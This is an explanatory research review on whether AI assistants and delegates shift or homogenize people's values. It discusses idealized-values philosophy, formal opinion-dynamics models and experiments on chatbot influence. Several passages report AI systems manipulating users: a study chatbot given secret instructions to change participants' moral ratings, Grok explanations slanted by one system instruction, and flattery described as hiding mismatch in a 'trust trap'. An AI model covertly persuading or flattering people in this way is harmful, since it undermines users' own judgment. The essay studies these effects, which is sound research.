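Reflection may not lead even one person to a single set of values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He is sympathetic to the view but doubts that it picks out a single answer. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, and most people who read it become egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on him. His idealized self would be an egoist if it had read the novel, but might still be an altruist if it had not. The egoist and the altruist would disagree about whether the novel enlightens its readers or brainwashes them.

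The difficulty remains even if the person has all the relevant information. Carlsmith points out that someone who learned everything might arrive at different values depending on the order in which they learned it. He also might not trust a version of himself that knew everything, because it would be so unlike him. He imagines one with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can explain the appeal only by a vague analogy with abstract jazz.

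The person also can't easily settle which idealization counts. If Ruth chooses by her present attitudes, she may be torn between two weeks in the new city and a month alone, and she could choose wrongly. If she relies on her idealized attitudes, the reasoning is circular, because someone must first specify which idealization produced them. Her idealized self's approval of the process that created it is not enough, because a process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also leave her grateful for it.

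Carlsmith still thinks some choices would be mistakes, such as eating as many bricks as possible, which hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to do. Similarly, every sensible idealization of Ruth might agree that she shouldn't cut off contact with her parents, while some might favor the job and others favor staying. A delegate could rely on the agreement about her parents, but by selecting the procedure for idealizing her, it would help to decide whether she should take the job.

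Yudkowsky offers a way to measure how much influence comes from choosing the procedure. He would let programmers try a second or even a third definition of what humanity wants if the first failed, but he calls it gerrymandering if they go through many in search of a result they like. Three tries give the chooser about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and sixteen would give 4. Ruth's choice between taking the job and staying is only one bit, so a delegate that can choose between two reasonable procedures has complete control over the outcome if the two lead to different answers and it knows beforehand which leads to which.

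### Different routes to one conclusion

Carlsmith's argument suggests that one way to tell discovery from steering is to ask whether delegates with different defaults, orders of argument and starting points would bring the same person to the same conclusion. If they would, the conclusion probably reflects the facts and something stable about the person. Otherwise, it depends on how the delegate guided the person's reflection, and whoever chose that approach influenced the conclusion.

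Ruth can think about the job for the first time only once, so a researcher would have to compare groups of similar people. As in the earlier example, the researcher could randomly assign people to questions about ambition or questions about parents, then give each person the other set. The table shows two possible results, again with invented numbers.

| Order of questions | Would accept after the first set | After both sets, if order hardly matters | After both sets, if the first set sticks |
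|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition, then parents | 80 | 54 | 74 |
| Parents, then ambition | 30 | 52 | 37 |

If the order of the questions hardly matters, the early gap of 50 points came from what each group had not yet considered, and it almost disappears once both groups have considered everything. If the first set of questions has a lasting effect, a gap of 37 points remains even though both groups have answered the same questions. The researcher could vary the defaults by using delegates from different companies, and the starting points by asking some people to begin with the case for going and others with the case for staying.

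Similar totals could still hide differences between individuals, because the 54 people who accept in one group may not be the same sort of people as the 52 in the other. A delegate might try to get around this by simulating Ruth on every route. But if the model default filled the gaps in her record the same way each time, the simulations could reach the same conclusion for that reason alone. Ruth would do better to take her provisional conclusion to a delegate built on a different model and ask for the best case against it.

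Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose that Ruth would reach one answer on good reflection, that going and staying are equally likely to be that answer, and that a delegate finds it 70% of the time. If three delegates make independent errors and all recommend the job, the chance that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If they are copies that always make the same errors, the chance stays at 70%. If they share an answer half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 76%. Agreement among a million delegates running on one model about what people owe their parents could therefore be little more evidence than the answer of one delegate.

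Using models from several companies should help, but less than if the models were independent, because models trained on similar text can share defaults. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments hand over power only if the leading companies' AIs all agree on the plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. He intends this to protect against a company that builds an AI to serve its own interests, and it suits that purpose because a rival's AI would have no reason to agree. It is less convincing as a test of moral truth, because models can make the same mistake without colluding.

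Agreement would be much stronger evidence if people from very different cultures, working with delegates that had sharply opposed defaults, kept reaching the same conclusion by independent routes than if a thousand similar people reached it with similar delegates. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that shared human preferences are too vague to lead people to exactly the same moral view. If people do converge that closely, something about the world must be causing it, such as better arguments for one view, and the same cause should lead some AIs and aliens to that view too.

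Even agreement across different routes of reflection would not be conclusive. Carlsmith worries that, whatever route he took to full information, every version of him might come to accept the same wrong idea because it was hard to resist. Someone also has to decide which routes to include. Hardly any conclusion would hold across all routes if brainwashing counted as one, but including only calm, orderly discussion might make agreement too easy to find.

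Different routes of reflection can also lead to different answers without any manipulation. Ruth's two options may be on a par, as in the hard choices that Lang discusses, and two scrupulous delegates could then lead her to different cities. Yudkowsky advises leaving the options open in such cases and waiting for people to decide. A delegate following this advice would tell Ruth which questions tend to lead people toward the job and which toward home, without presenting either answer as what she really wants.

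She could also reject a conclusion that every route supported. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be someone like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

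## Does influence on individuals add up? Models of a whole population

If every delegate shifts its principal's values a little each month, the effect on the population depends mostly on where the delegates pull them. Pulls toward a million different points may slow changes in people's values without making people more alike, while even a weak pull toward one shared point can make them more alike. People also influence one another, so a change in one person may spread or fade. Several research groups have modeled this mathematically. Their models show what follows from a given amount of influence, but the researchers have to choose that amount because nobody has measured it for delegates.

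### Four influences on each person

The record that follows its user and pulls the user back is one part of a larger model by Tomašev and colleagues. V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's record of them, and E for the environment, meaning the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. If the nursing homes in Ruth's town closed, for example, E would move toward family. At each step,

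change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + s(A − V) + w(E − V) + a small random change

where A is the average of the person's neighbors in a social network. The four numbers set how strongly the assistant influences its user (α), how quickly the assistant learns (λ), how strongly neighbors influence the person (s), and how quickly people learn from their own experience (w). By default, α and λ are 0.1, and s and w are 0.05.

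If E moves steadily in one direction, the user follows but never catches up. Leaving out neighbors and random changes, the user's lag settles at

(α + λ) / (λ × w) = 0.2 / 0.005 = 40 steps of drift.

Without an assistant, the user's lag would be 1/w, or 20 steps. The record is another 10 steps behind the user, so if a delegate acted on it, its actions would suit the conditions of 50 steps ago. If the assistant learned three times as fast, the user's lag would fall to about 27 steps, but it can't fall below 20 however fast the assistant learns. A step has no fixed length in the model, so these figures compare populations with and without assistants and don't predict a delay in years.

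In one extension that resembles guided reflection, the assistant also filters what its user learns about the world, so the user learns partly from E and partly from the record. If each makes up half of what the user perceives, the default lag rises from 40 steps to 90.

### A personal record delays people without making them alike

The lag exists because E keeps moving. Suppose instead that E changes once and then stays still. The person whose mother fell ill starts at 4, and 7 is now the value that suits his circumstances. He covers nine tenths of the distance in 45 steps without an assistant and in about 97 with one. But he ends at 7 in both cases, because the record M eventually equals his value V, which makes the assistant's pull α(M − V) zero.

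This is the model's most important result for the question of convergence. If the circumstances of four people favor weights of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and nobody else influences them, they will settle at those weights with or without assistants. A purely personal assistant causes anchoring, which alone doesn't reduce the spread.

The same algebra gives less support to the third view. When neighbors influence one another, the assistant's pull still vanishes at equilibrium, so an assistant that reminds people of their past values delays the point at which they give in to social pressure but doesn't prevent it. To protect the man with the sick brother permanently, his delegate would have to keep a record of his values that stayed the same as he gave in, which Lang calls dropping anchor.

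The random changes that the derivation leaves out create one exception. If many people share the same E and differ only because each tries out new values at random, the record pulls each of them back from these experiments. With the default settings, the model's equations imply that the variance from this source falls by about 40%. The default experiments are tiny, so the loss is small in absolute terms, but it would matter in a population whose differences came mainly from people trying things out. Tomašev and colleagues observe a related effect in their simulations, where users with strongly influential assistants need to explore more to keep up with a changing environment.

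They also simulated sudden shocks. In a run of 150 steps, a population with α at 0.5 stayed far from its new optimum after a large shock, and they describe it as trapped. A population with α at 0.1 recovered. But they also prove that the system always returns to equilibrium if the environment then stays still, so value lock-in in the basic model is a long delay. For a single user with otherwise default settings, half of the remaining gap closes every 89 steps when α is 0.5 and every 31 steps when it is 0.1, so the simulation probably stopped while the first population was still recovering.

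Users might not notice the delay. In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as its record matches their values, and the two can match closely while both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and flattery makes it worse by hiding any mismatch.

### Three sources of convergence

To make people alike, the model needs something that connects them. Tomašev and colleagues work through two groups whose circumstances favor opposite values, +1 and −1. The groups can influence each other, and the developer can also add a fixed set of values, C, that pulls on every assistant's record. If C is neutral, at 0, the first group settles at

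w / (w + c + 2s), where c = α × k / (λ + k)

and k is the weight of the developer's values. The second group settles at the same distance below zero.

Suppose the groups have no contact and k is 0.1. The record then follows the user and the developer equally, so it settles halfway between the two. This makes the assistant's effective pull toward C 0.05. Experience pulls the first group toward +1 with the same strength, so the group stops at +0.5.

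| Social influence (s) | Developer's weight (k) | Groups settle at | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 and −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.33 and −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.06 |

The second row shows the outcome that worries people who hold the second view. People who never meet become much more alike because their assistants share a target. The pull toward that target never disappears, since the record never fully catches up with its user. If C were 0.6 instead of 0, the groups would settle at +0.8 and −0.2, which is just as close together, but the average would also move from 0 to 0.3. Personalization weakens the effect. If C were 0 and the assistants learned three times as fast, the groups would stop at about +0.67 and −0.67.

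The third row contains no influence from assistants at all, and it shows more convergence than the second. With these settings, ordinary social influence does more to make people alike than the developer does. As it grows very strong, both groups end at the average of their two optima, which suits neither of them. (A forecast that leans toward the population average would also act as a shared target, even if no developer had chosen it.)

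Assistants can also influence one another, for example when companies train models on text that other models wrote. In an extension of the model, each assistant's record moves toward the other assistants' records as well as its own user. If two assistants influence each other with a strength of 0.1, two users who have no contact settle at about +0.43 and −0.43, while their assistants' records settle at +0.14 and −0.14. The records resemble each other more than either resembles its user, so delegates that acted on them would behave more alike than the people they represented. Fell's agents were also more alike than their principals, but presumably because they all used the same model.

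### When circumstances depend on people's values

So far, E has changed for outside reasons. But laws, workplaces and services partly follow what people value. A country where most people expect to care for their parents may never build many nursing homes, and its shortage of nursing homes then makes caring for parents the sensible choice. Tomašev and colleagues add this by letting E move toward the population's average values at a rate κ. If outside forces alone would move E at a speed of 1, it now moves at

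1 / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)).

With κ at 0.05, the speed is a half without assistants and a third with them. Assistants make people change more slowly, which slows their institutions, and the slower institutions give people less reason to change. The paper calls this double stagnation. It is a slowdown across a whole society, and it would occur even if people stayed as different from one another as before.

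The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which an assistant weakens its influence while its user is far from E and restores it once the user has caught up. The assistant must also learn faster during the change, because otherwise the record stays near the old values and later pulls the user back.

To apply this remedy for anchoring, a delegate would have to know how far its principal is from E, and so what values suit her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need some proxy for this. If one company supplied the same proxy to all its delegates, people far from the company's idea of good values would lose the anchor that slows social pressure, while people close to it would keep theirs, so the remedy could add to convergence.

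### What the model takes for granted

Tomašev and colleagues treat E as the right direction of change, so they count every delay as a loss. They admit that this assumption fails when a society drifts toward something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and the extra 20 steps of lag would then be useful. The model also has no term for reflection. Its assistants pull people toward their past values, but a delegate that predicted what people would want on reflection would pull them toward values they had never held. Such a prediction may contain much more of the model default than a record of past values does, and would then behave more like C than like M.

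The model also assumes that everyone is equally easy to influence, on every value and at all times. Trust affects how much people delegate, but it doesn't change α, so the assistant still influences a user who has almost stopped using it at full strength. Uneven use could increase the spread. If half of a population had assistants and E drifted steadily at the default speed of 0.002 per step, users would lag by 0.08 and everyone else by 0.04, creating a small gap between the two groups.

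The most important assumption is that people move toward the average of their neighbors' beliefs, as in the DeGroot model, a standard model of opinion from 1974. In that model, everyone in a connected network ends up with the same belief, even without AI. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) adds an AI that retrains on the population, and finds that in stable conditions the long-run outcome depends only on the average distortion in society and the distortion in the AI. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) likewise compares the consensus that people reach with and without an AI that summarizes their beliefs. Both papers can help assess whether AI leads people to a worse consensus, but they can't show that AI causes the consensus, because social averaging would have produced one anyway.

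Other rules preserve disagreement. In bounded-confidence models, people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own, and the population can split into lasting clusters. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, people from different groups blended together in a random network, but the groups separated when people periodically dropped their contacts and reconnected to the ten others most like them. Whether delegates introduce people to strangers or to others like themselves could therefore matter as much as what the delegates say about values.

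### A model that learns from the people it influences

Companies also train a single model on many people's conversations, and its answers can influence what people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) asks whether this loop could make a population permanently confident in a false belief.

In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and each keeps taking new, imperfect measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each person's a weight of a. Each person then combines the AI's answer with their own measurements, giving the AI's answer a weight of b. People treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. The AI then learns from these updated beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

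Suppose there are 100 people. One person's measurement reaches the AI with weight a and returns to 100 people with weight b, so a round trip multiplies its total weight by 100ab. If that product is 0.9, an old measurement has almost no weight after 50 trips. If it is 1.1, the measurement counts for about 117 times its original weight, and new evidence can no longer compete with it. In general, when

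(N − 1) × a × b > 1,

the probability that the population ends at the truth is zero. At or below 1, everyone reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. A larger population doesn't cross it automatically, since people may give less weight to each voice in a larger crowd.

People in the theorem's model come to agree on both sides of the threshold, because they are all measuring the same thing. The threshold determines only whether they agree on the truth or on an early mistake. That mistake could be small, since the early errors of 100 independent people partly cancel out. The model applies only loosely to Ruth's choice, because no measurement would tell her how much she ought to care about her family. But on any subject, people may become too confident if they mistake their own opinions, repeated in an AI's answer, for confirmation.

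Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model. They treated it as an expert, but it had only summarized their own opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they had clustered around 0.9.

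Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so something in the language model must have pushed them toward one side. Later simulations give good reason to suspect that the result depends on which model is used. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), agents played by Llama mostly moved from the extremes to mildly positive opinions, while agents played by Gemma in the same set-up stayed divided about equally between the two extremes for 100 rounds. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) includes a test in which the agents had no discussion with each other. The spread of their opinions still grew from 0.47 to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fell from 0.47 to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. Convergence in a simulation may therefore come from a tendency of the model used to play the people.

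### Falling diversity in ChatGPT logs

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It covers about a year and contains 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated programs, extracted about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged them in a tree with general topics at the top. They scored the diversity of what users wrote from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

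Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Both trends were statistically significant, so the logs don't show a general decline.

The more interesting test is whether diversity started to fall faster when the website switched to a new version of a model. It should if new versions have learned from recent users and feed their ideas back to them. Most other causes change gradually and shouldn't produce a sudden bend on those dates. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downward at all three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. The result for the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch is less certain, because only two of the six measures show a significant fall there and one points upward.

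Qiu and colleagues also followed the 1% of users who chatted most, adjusting for differences between users, time, language and other factors. All six measures fell with each additional update, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. For example, topic entropy, which is higher when messages spread evenly over many topics, fell by about 0.11 per update (p = 0.035). The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

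Several other explanations remain possible:

- The user base may have changed. New versions could attract people with narrower interests, or drive away people with unusual ones. The analysis of heavy users reduces this problem by comparing people with themselves, but it is also the weaker result.
- Work may have moved between models. People might take specialized tasks from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-turbo, which would lower diversity in one and raise it in the other. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference for moral and political concepts.
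- A new version may simply be better at some tasks, so that people bring it more of those. This could last for months without anyone's opinions changing.

Even if the updates did cause a drop, it would be a drop in the variety of subjects, not in the range of opinions about them. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. The logs are a good reason to test the feedback loop, but they don't show that people's values became more alike.

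### AI between people

An AI can also change what people hear from one another. If Ruth's delegate drafts her messages and her sister's delegate summarizes them, a slight slant in either delegate could affect a conversation that both women think of as private.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured such slants directly. They asked nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving each writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the opinion in each post before and after editing. Models from different companies shifted the posts in largely similar directions. Gemma, for instance, made posts more favorable to feminism and legal abortion. A model's stated opinion predicted the slant of its edits only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. The models' stated opinions of atheism tended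 to be favorable, but their edits made posts less favorable to it, so a questionnaire about a delegate's opinions might not reveal how it edits letters.

They put this slant into the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people listen to their neighbors but keep returning to their own initial opinions, so disagreement lasts. In the simplest version, the AI moves every expressed opinion a fraction p of the way toward a point it treats as neutral. If everyone gives weight h to their initial opinion and influence balances across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by

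(1 − h) / (h + (1 − h)p)

times the AI's one-off effect on the population's initial opinions.

Suppose two communities never talk to each other, and one starts at 0.25 and the other at 0.75. The AI's neutral point is 0.8, p is 0.1 and h is 0.3. Editing everyone's posts once would raise the average expressed opinion by 0.03. After neighbors read one another's edited posts many times, the average rises by about 0.057, nearly twice as much. The communities settle at about 0.35 and 0.76, so the gap also shrinks by about a fifth. An AI that never tries to persuade anyone can therefore cause both directional drift and homogenization.

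Simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users applied Gemma's measured slants and had 60% of users edit their posts with AI. The resulting shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the smaller side. Although the slants were measured, the spread of opinion was simulated on the assumption that readers take an edited post as the writer's real view. People who know that a friend uses AI to write may discount what they read.

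A company can also change such a slant easily. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature on X in which the AI model Grok explains other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference came mainly from a single instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant.

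### Measurements that would decide between the models

A randomized trial could show whether delegates pull people toward their own past values or toward shared ones. Researchers would give some people a delegate that works only from their record, give others one that fills gaps in the record with a model default, and give the rest no delegate. They would then follow everyone through a real change, such as the birth of a child or a parent's illness. If delegates anchor people to their own past values, those values should change more slowly, with little effect on how widely values vary across the group. If delegates pull people toward shared values, people in different circumstances should move closer together, even if they have no contact. Assigning people to delegates from different companies would show whether those shared values differ by company.

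If scores follow a bell curve, such a trial would need about 12,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in variance with a single survey. A trial large enough to detect a shift in the average could easily be too small to detect convergence.

The trial should also record how quickly delegates learn, because the lag in Tomašev and colleagues' model depends on the ratio of α to λ. If personalization doubles both, the lag doesn't change. There is some evidence that the two rise together. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a controversial topic with a chatbot, and both sides shifted their positions more when the chatbot had information about the person. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also found the strongest influence with personalized models, but it used language models to simulate the people.

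Measuring social influence requires randomly assigning delegates to whole towns or friendship groups instead of individuals. If delegates affect people through their friends, they will also affect some people who have no delegate, and a trial that used those people as its comparison group would underestimate the effect. Researchers would also need to record who talks to whom, because the same influence can make a population's values converge or split it into clusters, depending on whether people drop friends who disagree with them.

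To test the feedback loop, a company could keep a random half of its users on the old version when it releases a new one, which would remove the problem of a changing user base. It could also train two otherwise identical versions, one with recent conversations and one without, and survey users' opinions as well as count their topics. Qiu and colleagues' explanation predicts that only the version trained on recent conversations will narrow what people think. It also predicts that the effect will weaken if users learn that the AI's answer partly repeats what people like them have already said, which the company could test by telling half of them.

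## Do conversations with AI move values and make people more alike?

Experiments with chat assistants are the closest evidence available on how far delegates would move people's values, but many of them measure something other than values. An AI can change what a person writes without changing their opinion, and it can change their opinion of one case without changing their general values. Even if a group's average values shift, its members may not have become more alike.

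### Ten minutes with a "thinking partner"

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran an experiment close to guided reflection. They gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, which resembles Ruth's, someone must choose between a better-paid, more senior job in another city and staying with a partner in a city they prefer. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then answered part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

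For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 participants each). The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without advocating any value, recommending an action or settling the dilemma. The remaining 50 participants read a fixed text, compiled from the same three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The comparison therefore measures the effect of talking with an AI relative to reading AI-written text.

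The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants rate how much they resemble each one, from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues combined the ratings into four groups of values. Openness to change covers independence and new experience, and self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers subtracted each participant's average rating before calculating

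personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

The weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A score of 0 means that personal and social values matter equally to someone.

All four groups started on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversation, the three chat groups were on the personal side. Compared with the readers, they had moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the movement came from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point. Participants' raw ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, barely changed, but its relative importance fell because they rated values in general a little higher.

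So a conversation with an assistant can change the values people report minutes later, even when the assistant recommends nothing. Participants who rated their assistant more favorably did not shift significantly more than others.

### Why three companies' models moved people the same way

The averages of the three chat groups moved in almost the same direction, although the models came from different companies. Rahman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models share an outlook. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) offers some support. It maps the value profiles of people and language models together, and people form five clusters while the models are close together at the edge. The larger commercial models are nearest to the more optimistic and open-minded people. The map reduces ten dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so it is better evidence that the models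 resemble one another than of how far they are from people. Chen and colleagues' finding that models tend to put growth ahead of connection also suggests a shared outlook.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of the models' values from the effect of conversation itself. The chat groups spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and they had to put their thoughts into words. Perhaps anyone who talks at length about a stranger's career becomes more sympathetic to ambition. The study had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, which would have tested this. It also asked people to advise strangers. Ruth might be harder to move on a decision about her own family, or she might be easier to move because she would talk for longer and disclose more.

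### Moral verdicts in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often people let an AI make value judgments for them in ordinary use. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, call a value judgment inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values. In their example, someone who believes a forest matters puts economic needs first because of pressure they didn't notice in a conversation with an AI.

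A transcript rarely shows what someone's own values are, so the researchers measured the potential for inauthentic judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, the AI helps users clarify their own values. At the moderate level, a user regularly asks the AI for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. At the severe level, a user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI.

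Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 severe cases daily. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. The researchers found at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In a typical case, a user asked whether a partner's behavior was acceptable, received a confident verdict on the partner's character, and did not argue.

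Sharma and colleagues then looked for cases in which the harm had happened. They found people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, some of whom said "it wasn't me", but no confirmed case of an inauthentic value judgment. This is weak reassurance, as the researchers acknowledge, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. A person whose values had shifted smoothly would have nothing to regret. If Ruth came to value her career more and then took the job, her judgment would fit her new values, and the transcript would not show whether it fitted her old ones.

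Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. A developer who trains on such ratings could therefore encourage the behavior, much as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed. They could not follow individuals across conversations, so the analysis shows how often people invite an AI to judge for them, but not how far their values move or whether they move together.

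### How long the change lasts

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift had mostly disappeared by the third dilemma, which participants considered without AI. The chat groups' scores fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the readers' rose by 0.11, and the remaining differences were between −0.06 and +0.08. Each group had only 50 people, so each of these estimates has a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way. The shift clearly weakened, but the experiment was too small to rule out that half of it remained.

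Even a temporary shift in values can matter if the person makes a decision before it fades. Ruth might post a letter accepting the job right after the conversation, before her old priorities return.

The effects of repeated conversations could accumulate. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 0.4 points and a fraction f of any accumulated shift remains when the next one begins. With regular use, the shift just after a conversation eventually levels off at 0.4 / (1 − f). If a tenth remains each time, this is 0.44 points, hardly more than the effect of a single conversation. If half remains, it is 0.8, and if nine tenths remain, it is 4. The last figure is implausibly large for a six-point scale, so the effect of each conversation would have to shrink as the shift grew. The result depends mostly on f, and a session of about half an hour provides very little evidence of how much would remain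 the next day.

Some effects last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and had a five-minute chat with a chatbot after each rating. Four of the chats were about the act, and in these the chatbot had secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. The other four chats were about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

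Among the 26 participants with complete ratings in both directions, the average rating for acts that the chatbot had argued were treated too leniently rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for acts it had argued were less serious fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings after the neutral chats stayed at about 5.4. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant.

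People who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. The average for the neutral chats would hide this, because drops in high ratings and rises in low ratings would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled out this explanation with additional analyses.

A bigger difficulty is that the study measured opinions about particular acts, despite the word "values" in its title. Participants rated the same eight acts each time and may have remembered the arguments or their previous answers. Changing someone's mind about one manager's nepotism doesn't necessarily change what they think about nepotism in general. Even participants' views on how severely to punish the people who committed these acts changed less consistently than their ratings of immorality, and the overall effect on punishment had disappeared after two weeks.

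The two experiments therefore don't show that values recover in minutes if an AI is neutral and stay changed for weeks if it persuades. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and a general questionnaire, which is a much harder test of persistence. The neutral chats in Hong Kong were unrelated to the acts, so they can't show whether an open-ended discussion of the same act would also have had a lasting effect. Delegates will probably fall between these cases, because they may have no instruction to persuade but can return to the same decision many times.

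### Whether the spread of values shrinks

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each participant's four value scores were from their group's average. A fall in this distance would mean that the group's members had become more alike. The table shows the changes relative to participants who read fixed text.

| | Shift toward personal focus after the conversation | Change in spread after the conversation | Change in spread one task later |
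|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Claude | +0.38 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.44 |

None of the changes in spread right after the conversation was statistically significant. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least 0.33 points, about a quarter of the initial distance. If everyone moved a quarter of the way toward the average, the variance would fall by about 44%. A fall of 5% or 10% across a country would matter a great deal, and this experiment would almost certainly have missed a fall that small.

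After one task, the spread had fallen significantly for ChatGPT and Gemini. To see what had changed, the researchers separated the direction of people's values from their magnitude. Suppose two people both rank achievement above tradition, but one rates them 6 and 2 and the other 4.5 and 3.5. Their priorities have the same direction but different magnitudes. If the second person's ratings changed to 5.5 and 2.5, the two would be more alike without either changing their ranking.

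Across the three chat groups, differences in magnitude shrank by 39% of their initial size compared with the readers, while differences in direction shrank by about 5%, which was well within the range of chance. On a separate measure of direction, the spread narrowed by 5.2 degrees, but the study could reliably detect only changes of 22.8 degrees or more.

Rahman and colleagues therefore report no detectable convergence in the direction of values. This is a narrower claim than saying that people did not become more alike, because a fall in the spread of magnitudes is also a form of homogenization. That spread did fall in the chat groups relative to the readers, but oddly, only after the average shift had mostly faded. About half of the relative fall came from the readers becoming more varied. The result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

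The participants' advice did not become detectably more alike either, even though each model said very similar things to everyone who discussed the same dilemma. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, one model's replies to different people averaged almost 0.9, while the participants' own messages averaged about 0.5. People reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model, but they added enough of their own thinking to keep the advice varied.

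Teng and colleagues' experiment shows how persuasion could reduce the spread even when an AI argues for no particular doctrine. Their chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. In the group of 26, the gap between them narrowed from 4.3 points to 2.3 over two weeks. The same people gave the high and low ratings, to different acts, so the figure doesn't measure convergence between people. But if one person rated an act high and another rated it low, a chatbot with the same instruction would push their ratings toward each other. A delegate that always presented the other side for balance could have a similar effect.

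### More alike on paper

The evidence for convergence is much stronger in what people write with AI. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,939 UK writers and 11,091 readers. In the main experiment, writers gave their views on political proposals as a numerical rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these three, chosen at random, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

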